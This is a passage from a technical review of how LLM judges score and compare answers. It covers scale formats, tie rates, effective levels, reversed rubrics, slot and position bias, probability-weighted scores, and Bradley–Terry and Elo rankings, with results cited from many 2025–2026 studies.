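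Scores also have no fixed unit. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large an improvement as the step from 4 to 5, and one judge's 4 may not mean the same as another's. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges rate the same responses from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of them, while GPT-4o tended to give a 4. A 4 was therefore lower than usual for DeepSeek-V3 but ordinary for GPT-4o.

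### Quality, plausibility and probability

Scales with the same numbers can measure different things. The table shows the labels from Gondara and colleagues' quality scale next to those from a five-point plausibility scale.

| Score | Quality of an answer | Plausibility of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | Impossible |
| 2 | Poor | Technically possible |
| 3 | Acceptable | Plausible |
| 4 | Good | Likely |
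| 5 | Excellent | Very likely |

The quality scale covers the whole answer, including how well it is written, while the plausibility scale covers only how likely a claim seems to the rater. For example, raters could differ on the true claim that the Prime Minister of Australia has an official residence in Sydney. Someone who assumes that prime ministers live only in the capital might call it "technically possible", while someone who has visited Kirribilli House would choose "very likely", the highest rating on the scale, which has no level for certainty.

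At the bottom of the scale, judges that agree on the facts can still give a false claim different scores. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false because the capital is Canberra, but Australia could have chosen Sydney. One judge might rate the claim 1 because it is false, and another might rate it 2 because it describes a possible world. A prompt can prevent this by stating how to rate claims that the judge identifies as false.

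A probability that a statement is true has a fixed meaning. If a judge assigns 80% to each of 100 statements, about 80 should be true, and an evaluator can check whether they are. The plausibility labels don't convert neatly into probabilities, because one rater may use "plausible" for anything above 20% and another only for claims around 50%. Spacing the five labels evenly at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% would imply more precision than the raters gave.

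Extra detail affects the three measures differently. Adding a relevant fact to an answer can raise its quality by making it more complete. It can't raise the probability that everything in the answer is true, because each new claim could be wrong. A careful rater will judge the longer answer no more plausible than the shorter one, but a less careful rater may find it more convincing.

The experiments in the rest of this section used ratings of quality, correctness, sentence similarity and related properties, not this plausibility scale. Their results suggest ways the scale could fail, but someone would have to test it to find out whether it does.

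### The effective number of levels

A scale with few levels produces many ties. When a judge has to find the best of several answers and two share the top score, the software can only pick between them at random.

The tie probability is the chance that two randomly drawn answers have the same score. If pₖ is the share of answers that receive score k, then:

> tie probability = Σ pₖ²

The inverse of the tie probability, 1/Σ pₖ², is the effective number of levels, meaning the number of equally used levels that would produce the same tie probability. Suppose a judge rates ten answers from 1 to 5 and gives one 2, one 3, six 4s and two 5s. The tie probability is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.42, so the five-level scale has only about 1/0.42 ≈ 2.4 effective levels for these answers.

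In October 2026 Gondara and colleagues measured this for five formats. They used 4,000 prompts and 15,406 responses, about four per prompt, from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from several models. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) evaluated every response in every format. The formats were the verdict, the two scales, a comparison of each response with one fixed response to the same prompt, and a comparison of every possible pair of responses. The ranges in the table cover the three judges.

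| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT or REJECT | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Comparison with one fixed response | 0.26–0.37 | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Comparison of all pairs | 0.04–0.07 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, but its effective number of levels was only two to three times as large. Each judge used between 33 and 37 of the 101 possible scores. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of Nemotron's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. Four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's output.

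Counting the distinct scores a judge uses overstates its precision, because a score it gives once counts as much as one it gives thousands of times. The count also depends on sample size. With a third of the responses, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to about 28, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

Format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability, and the choice of judge for 0.4%. This is partly because a two-level scale can't have a tie probability below one half. But all three judges also used most of the capacity of the two short scales and only 7 to 10% of the capacity of the 0–100 scale. Earlier data from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. In 2025 they had GPT-4o score pairs of answers from RewardBench without a rationale, and always took the most likely score. Moving from a 1–9 scale to a 1–99 scale raised the share of tied pairs from 17% to 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B,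 the share fell from 35% to 24%.

Fewer ties are only an advantage if the finer distinctions are real. Gondara and colleagues checked how often each judge's top response was also a top response according to GPT-4's scores, which come with UltraFeedback. A random choice would match 35.7% of the time. DeepSeek matched on 50.5% of prompts with ACCEPT or REJECT, 58.2% with ratings from 1 to 5 and 60.7% with scores from 0 to 100. Qwen's results were almost the same, and Nemotron's were lower but in the same order. Comparing all pairs produced the fewest ties, but its top choices matched less often than those of the 0–100 scale for every judge, at least partly because of slot bias. (Kendall's τ_b often ranked the verdicts first because of the way it treats ties.)

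### Effects on training

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a model trained on the selected responses. They used DeepSeek's scores to choose one response per prompt, breaking ties at random, and kept the best 10, 25 or 50% of those. For comparison, they also chose responses at random and by length. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, three times on each selection and three times on the whole pool, using different random seeds, for a total of 66 models.

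Each model answered 300 new prompts. Four other judges compared its answers with the responses that GPT-4 had rated highest, seeing each pair in both orders. Selecting by score clearly helped. When the researchers kept half of the responses, selecting by 1–5 scores gave a win rate 5 to 11 percentage points higher than random selection, depending on the judge. The gain was 4 to 9 points with 0–100 scores and 3 to 9 points with verdicts, and the gain from verdicts was statistically significant with three of the four judges.

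No format clearly beat another according to more than one judge. ACCEPT or REJECT verdicts did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and selection size, and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11. All four judges evaluated the same trained models, so the 12 results are not independent and are weaker evidence than they appear. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 points, so the verdict format may have a small disadvantage that the experiment could not establish.

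The formats produced similar results even though they selected mostly different training data. When the researchers kept 10% of the responses, two formats' selections shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Many different selections from this pool seem to have been good enough, so a more precise ranking could improve the results only slightly.

The study has other limits. It used GPT-4's scores as the reference instead of human ratings, so a format that matched those scores better may only have reproduced GPT-4's preferences more closely. The training experiment used only DeepSeek's scores, one pool of responses and one trained model. The judges used greedy decoding, which creates many of the ties. Gondara and colleagues recommend the 1–5 or 0–100 scale over a verdict for choosing training data, and their results on ties support that better than their training results do.

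### How the range moves scores

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters give equivalent scores on different scales, for example by doubling their scores when the range changes from 0–5 to 0–10. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and open-ended conversation. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a wider range did not allow finer scoring.

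The average human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. But the best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for MT-Bench conversations (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5) and 0–100 for sentence similarity.

Agreement differed only slightly between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales, and much more between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.517 for MT-Bench to 0.905 for sentence similarity. These results support testing the scale on the task at hand, but only weakly support preferring 0–5 everywhere.

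In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested 13 scoring ranges, some of them deliberately strange. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the responses, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale before comparing them. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the same responses judged by the same criteria averaged 97.4 on a 0–5 scale, 93.3 on a 0–10 scale and 88.3 on a 0.3–0.7 scale.

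A further test with ranges one unit wide suggests a cause. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have used the round number as its top mark, although 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on an ordinary 0–100 scale. When the range was 6.0 to 7.0, where 7.0 was the maximum, only 16.0% differed by that much.

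Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent response helped more on mathematics problems than on Arena-Hard. For mathematics problems scored on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the results on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. It is usually easy to tell when a mathematics answer deserves full marks, but much harder for an open-ended response.

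Ordinary scales have a milder version of the problem, and people are more likely to use them than a range like 6.2 to 7.2. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 20% of scores moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10. The effect also varied widely between judges. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

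### Reversed scales

Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs, since a judge can give different scores even when the prompt doesn't change. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same group, separates this variation from the effect of changing the prompt. The researchers reversed the numbers on a scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, but kept the descriptions of quality the same. They then converted each reversed score r back to the usual direction with 6 − r. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same result either way.

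The seven judges also scored everything a second time on the normal scale. The table gives results for four of them on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. The last column shows how much agreement fell beyond the judge's usual inconsistency.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
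| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 changed their scores about equally often when the scale was reversed. Gemma almost always repeated its score when the prompt stayed the same, so most of its changes came from the reversal. GPT-5.4, however, changed its score nearly as often with an unchanged prompt as with a reversed scale. Across the seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal caused some extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations.

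This shows that a scale's numbers, as well as the descriptions attached to them, affect the result. It doesn't show that ordinary scales give wrong scores, because judges were probably trained on far more scales where high numbers are good and may make more mistakes on a reversed one. Averaging the scores from the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, but the gains were small and each answer needed two judgements.

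### The order of options and criteria

A rubric that describes what each score means is, in effect, a multiple-choice question, and judges can prefer an option because of its position. Li, Dou and colleagues tested this on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 17%.

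Those percentages include the judges' ordinary variation. Even with greedy decoding, GPT-4o-mini did not repeat 10% of its scores in the SummEval test above. Changed scores are also not necessarily worse. GPT-4o's rankings on BiGGen Bench agreed slightly better with human ratings when the descriptions ran from 5 to 1.

Adding a reference answer labelled 5 had a bigger effect, changing 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, and it generally improved agreement with people. References labelled 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer a score close to the reference's. If a prompt includes only one scored example, that example should probably deserve full marks.

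In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured the preference for positions by rotating the five descriptions through ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Because the preference varies between judges, an evaluator can't correct for it without testing the particular judge.

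Averaging scores over the ten orders picked a different winner than a single fixed order did on 15 to 41% of prompts with several responses. Some of those changes may come from breaking ties, because averaging over different orders produces fractions, while repeating one order with greedy decoding gives nearly the same whole number every time.

When a prompt asks for separate scores on several qualities, the order of the criteria can also change a criterion's average score. The largest change was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

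Telling the judges to ignore the order of the descriptions made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced their preference for certain positions by about a third. Averaging over random orders also helped, mainly for the judges with strong preferences. For those judges, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten.

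### Clustering near the middle

People who rate things on a scale often avoid its ends, a habit called central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found a similar pattern in LLMs scoring the clock-drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock face showing a given time. A clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers gave 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

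GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image model trained specifically for the task. But it gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that people had scored 0, and gave a 1 to most of the others. It gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that people had scored 5, and usually gave them a 4. Accuracy within one point hides these errors, because a 1 counts as accurate for a drawing that people scored 0.

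Errors at the ends of a scale can only go toward the middle, so any imperfect rater will show some of this pattern. But 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% of the specialized model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models avoid extreme scores. That can't fully explain GPT-5's errors, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. It also seems to have had trouble telling the two apart.

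Showing 30 scored drawings (five per score) to GPT-5 raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the scores worse overall, so excessive caution about medical questions is unlikely to be the cause of its errors.

Judges' scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its judgements on the 0–5 scale. It was scoring a capable model's answers to benchmark questions, whereas the clock drawings were spread evenly across the scale by design. An evaluator can check for either kind of clustering by comparing the judge's scores with human scores at each level of the scale.

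### Probability-weighted scores

Instead of taking the likeliest score, as greedy decoding does, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores in *G-EVAL* in 2023, weighting each by its probability:

> weighted score = Σ k × P(k)

Here k is a possible score and P(k) is the probability that the judge gives it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
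|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.5 |

For A, the calculation is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3. With greedy decoding the two answers tie at 4, although the judge puts more of the remaining probability on 5 for A and on 3 for B. The weighted scores reflect this difference and put A ahead. The same method works for verdicts. The judge described earlier, which gave NO a probability of 0.80 and YES 0.18, would return about 0.18 instead of a plain NO.

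Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 with GPT-4o and three smaller judges. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without a rationale, the weighted average raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. On those pairs, the weighted average scored the better answer higher 72% of the time, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. When GPT-4o wrote a rationale first, the gain fell to 2.3 points, because a rationale concentrates the probability on fewer scores.

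Averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose answer B is long and the judge gives long answers higher scores, so that 0.30 of the probability moves from 3 to 5. The most likely score is still 4, so greedy decoding would hide the change, but the weighted score rises from 3.5 to 4.1. A weighted average can pick up small biases as well as small differences in quality. A tendency to choose the last option in a rubric would also affect the average, because it changes the probabilities.

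The average also treats the steps between scores as equal, which is hard to justify for a scale without a fixed unit. It can also hide uncertainty, because an answer that is certain to get a 3 has the same weighted score as one with equal chances of a 1 and a 5. Wang and colleagues tried lowering each average according to how far the probabilities spread below it, which would rank the second answer below the first. This improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

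## Preferences between two answers

Two answers with the same score can still differ in quality. A judge given both in one prompt can choose between them without a fixed standard for what a score of 4 means. Some prompts also have the judge rate the size of the difference. Gondara and colleagues, for example, used five labels, from "A much better" to "B much better".

### From single choices to a ranking

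A judge may favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer that wins in both orders wins the comparison. If the winner changes with the order, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of prompt changes in LLM applications, recommends declaring a tie or sending the pair to a person. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 to compare versions of a question-answering system, counts such pairs as ties.

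The judge's probabilities for each label can resolve some of these conflicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up each outcome's probability over the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total. Suppose that with answer X first, the judge gives X a 0.50 chance of winning and Y 0.40. With Y first, it gives X 0.30 and Y 0.60. The remaining 0.10 goes to a tie each time. The most likely labels conflict, so the simple rule returns a tie. But the totals are 0.80 for X, 1.00 for Y and 0.20 for a tie, so Y wins.

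To compare two models, evaluators repeat this over many questions and report a win rate, often counting a tie as half a win. A model with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses has a win rate of 60%. With more than two models, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength s:

> P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose model X beats Y in 75% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in two thirds. X is then three times as strong as Y, and Y twice as strong as Z, so strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit the results. The formula predicts that X would beat Z in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, even if the two are never compared directly. If they are compared and X wins only 70%, no strengths fit all three results exactly, and the software finds the strengths that make all the results together most likely.

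Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used the common form:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 191 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Elo updates both ratings after every comparison, so the final ratings depend on the order of the results. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings.

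Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 pairings, but comparing one fixed opponent with each of the others takes only 19. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested this shortcut with Qwen3-235B as the judge. Rankings built from a single opponent had an average Kendall's τ of 0.902 with the ranking from all pairs. τ was 0.965 with GPT-4.5 as the opponent but 0.835 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Agreement with a human ranking averaged only 0.415, so the judge was probably a larger source of error than the shortcut.

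### Winning without being correct

A preference only ranks one answer above the other, so a false answer can win, as in the earlier choice between the Sydney paragraph and "Melbourne". A tie doesn't show that both answers are false either, because it can also mean that both are good or that the judge's choice changed with their order.

Combining many preferences doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough to use. If every Bradley–Terry strength were ten times as large, the predicted win rates would stay the same, so no fixed strength can serve as a passing mark. A group of models that got every question wrong could have the same win rates as a group that got every question right. An evaluator who needs to know whether the winner is good enough also needs a verdict or a score.

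### Differences hidden by tied scores

The main advantage of a comparison is that it can separate answers that get the same score. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 403 pairs of responses from a personal assistant. In one pair, the user had first insisted on a fully online degree and later accepted hybrid programs. The two responses were similar, except that one followed the updated preference and the other followed the old one. The five judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B.

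When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the correct one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% of pairs tied. In direct comparisons, the judges chose the correct response 89.0% of the time, averaged over both orders. Part of this gap comes from counting ties as failures. Breaking them at random would raise the scoring result to about 81%. But the wrong response scored higher in only 1.1% of pairs, so to reach 89.0% overall, the direct comparisons must have been right on at least 69% of the tied pairs. The judges could therefore detect many differences that their scores didn't show.

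The judges' success at comparing two responses doesn't mean they could judge one on its own, because a comparison shows them an alternative that makes the error easier to notice. In another test, the judges saw one response and had to decide whether it used the user's history correctly, too little or too much. The four judges with published individual results recognized between 32.0% and 66.5% of the errors.

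Ties are particularly costly when a judge has to choose the best of several answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. To measure the value of its choices, Landesberg used the share of the possible gain over random selection:

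> recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. If a random choice averaged 0.70 and the best answer 0.80, the judge's choices would average only 0.721.

The overall correlation looked better because it also reflected differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and GPT-5's scores often separated the two kinds. That doesn't help with choosing among four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied, and the top score was tied on 99% of prompts.

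Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly, which greatly improved its choices between two answers. But with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer. The table shows recovery for each method.

| Test | Judge | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
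| Best of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The first test included 500 easy pairs, which raised both methods' results. The last test is too small to support firm conclusions, and its 79.8% for scores is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main study. Still, these results show that better choices between two answers don't guarantee a better choice among four. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. Changing the judge can also help. On a 500-prompt sample, GPT-5.2 reached 69.4% with scores alone, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 18.6%.

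### Agreement between judges

Comparisons may also reduce disagreement between judges. If one judge consistently favors model X and another favors model Y, adding more questions won't reconcile them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study from September 2026, calculated the limit that this disagreement puts on the reliability of a single judge:

> ceiling = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Here σₛ² is the variance between the evaluated models, and σₛⱼ² is the variance due to judges favoring different models. A ceiling of 1 means that any judge would separate the models in the same way, given enough questions.

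When six current models graded answers on a generic 0–5 rubric, the ceiling ranged from 0.798 to 0.929 across four sets of questions. Adding three other judges, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the range to 0.600–0.792. Anand also had four judges compare models' answers with GPT-4o-mini's, showing each pair in both orders. There, σₛ² was 0.0801 and σₛⱼ² was only 0.0011, so the ceiling was 0.0801/(0.0801 + 0.0011), or 0.986.

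The comparison test was small, with 11 models in the final analysis and a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. Removing the oldest models, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, gave ceilings of 0.954 and 0.974 for the two orders. One of the intervals then started at 0.824. That interval overlaps with the results for the rubric under current judges, so the advantage of comparisons is less certain than it first appeared.

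The generic rubric was also a weak baseline. On the same MT-Bench questions, with the same eight judges, the benchmark's own prompt raised the ceiling for scores from 0.623 to 0.798. That prompt uses a 1–10 scale and gives reference answers for some questions. A high ceiling, like close agreement on a checklist, doesn't show that the judges are right.

### Measuring slot bias

Slot bias is a preference for the first or second position, regardless of which answer is there. In Anand's comparisons, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always put the new model first could show a typical gain even if the new model were no better. The effect also varied between models, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount from every win rate would not correct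 it.

Running both orders makes it possible to separate slot bias from a preference for an answer. Gondara and colleagues converted their five labels to a number v, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its bias toward slot A. The answer is in slot A on the first run and in slot B on the second:

> first run: v = q + b
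>
> second run: v = −q + b

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the preference, q, but not the sign of the position bias, b. Half the difference between the two results is therefore q, and half their sum is b. If a judge returns +2 and then 0, both q and b are 1, so it prefers the answer first shown in slot A but also favors that slot. If it returns +1 both times, q is 0 and b is 1, so its choice depends only on position. The method assumes that the five labels are evenly spaced. It can also be distorted near the ends of the scale, where a strong preference can hide the bias because the score cannot go any further.

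Over 500 answers per judge, b averaged −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a mild bias toward slot B. It averaged +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a strong bias toward slot A. An evaluator therefore can't assume that judges favor the first answer.

The judges also compared pairs of identical answers. Qwen returned a tie 99.6% of the time, DeepSeek 95.8% and Nemotron 42.3%. This test exposed Nemotron's severe bias but almost completely missed the milder bias of the other two, probably because identical texts are easy to recognize.

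Assigning slots by list order can turn slot bias into a serious selection error. When the judges compared all the answers to a prompt in pairs, the first answer on the list was always in slot A and the last was always in slot B. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron selected the first answer 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last 44.6% of the time. Each of these answers should have won about 25% of the time, since list order had almost nothing to do with quality.

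Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes the average advantage of a slot, but it can't supply information that the judge didn't provide. If a judge always chooses slot A, every pair ends in a tie.

### Cycles and conflicts with scores

Preferences can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If each of these preferences holds in two thirds of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, so its results don't show the cycle.

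Wang, Song and colleagues measured such contradictions in several judges released in 2023 and 2024. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicts as ties. The table gives the share of sets of four or five answers that contained at least one contradiction.

| Judge | Sets of four | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
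| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |

Larger sets have higher rates partly because they contain more groups of three. A set of five has ten, compared with four in a set of four.

Most of the contradictions involved ties rather than full cycles, such as X tying with Y and Y with Z while X beats Z. That pattern can be reasonable. If X is slightly better than Y, and Y slightly better than Z, each difference may be too small to notice while the difference between X and Z is not. Counting a pair as tied when the judge's choice changes with the order of the answers also creates more of these cases. When the researchers instead added up the probabilities from both orders, GPT-4o's contradiction rate for sets of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. Its choices also matched the human-checked labels slightly more often (81.5%, up from 78.7%).

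A judge's preferences can also conflict with its own scores. With scores from 1 to 5, this happened for 23.3% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 28.0% with GPT-4o. These figures include pairs in which the judge preferred the answer with the lower score and pairs in which it gave both answers the same score but preferred one. In the second case, the preference may reflect a difference too small for a five-point scale to capture. The conflict rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the score or the preference was wrong.

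### Better order or better placement

Comparisons can appear to improve a judge's ordering when they only spread its scores out. Huang and Zhou examined this in October 2026, using GPT-4o-mini to assess 232 machine learning conference submissions from their titles and abstracts alone. The model either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or compared pairs of papers. Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo ratings and stretched these to fill the same scale.

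Direct ratings and Elo ordered the papers about equally well, with Spearman correlations with human reviewers' scores of 0.422 and 0.410 respectively. But 97% of the direct ratings were between 6 and 8, and the cut-off for acceptance was 6. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, direct rating rejected 4.3% and Elo rejected 66.4%.

The researchers then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and gave each method its own cut-off, so that both rejected 59.5% of papers, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for direct rating but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo. Moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the papers, so direct rating had done badly at first because of where its ratings fell on the scale. Elo's apparent advantage came from where its own ratings fell, partly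 because the researchers had stretched them. Elo also needed 12.5 model calls per paper, compared with 3 for direct rating.

Neither method was good enough to use. Even with the new cut-offs, both were less accurate than rejecting every paper would have been, and choosing those cut-offs required knowing the true share of low-scoring papers. A new cut-off also can't separate tied papers. In the smaller sample, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct rating, so there was no way to pick a top 20 from those ratings.

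### When a forced choice is informative

If a judge gives two answers nearly the same score but still chooses a winner, the scores may have missed a real difference in quality, or there may be no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, June 2026) examined such choices with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. The judges compared 29 deliberately close pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order and with ties allowed. They also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

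On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices for a pair of answers differed from its most common choice for that pair, but the rate varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini made the same choice all 50 times on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on ten, while each judge had eight pairs on which more than 20% of its choices differed from the most common one. Several of the unstable pairs had almost no gap between the two answers' scores, so the winner of a single comparison could easily change in another run. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in the output, lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

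Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can amplify differences that are weak or don't exist. The instability supports this for some pairs, but the small score gaps are weaker evidence because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to separate them. The pairs also had no human labels, so the study can't show whether the stable choices were correct.

Landesberg's data do include reference scores, and they contain examples of both cases. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score in 78.5% of these pairs, recovering real differences that its own scores had missed. This rate rose from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. But about 520 other pairs tied on both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores,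 and GPT-5's direct comparisons produced only about 270 ties in the whole test, so it must have picked a winner in at least 250 pairs where the reference scores showed no difference.

A forced choice is most useful when one answer is likely to be better but the scale is too coarse to show it, and least useful when the answers may be equally good or the winner changes with the order of the answers or from run to run. An evaluator can test which case applies by giving the judge labelled pairs whose scores tie, including some that people also consider equal. Adding a tie option helps only if the judge uses it correctly.

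Repeating a comparison and taking the majority choice reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single choice matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable pairs, 15 votes reached only 90%. But voting can't correct a consistent bias, and if two answers are equally good, more votes only make an arbitrary winner look more certain.

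## Whether quality scores register factual errors

A single false claim can reverse a verdict on an answer's correctness but barely change its quality score. The verdict and the score often agree, because models that get the facts right also tend to write clear and complete answers. They diverge when an answer is well written but wrong, or correct but badly written. A quality score may not reflect an error because the judge failed to detect it, or detected it but gave it little weight.

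### Noticing an error and weighing it

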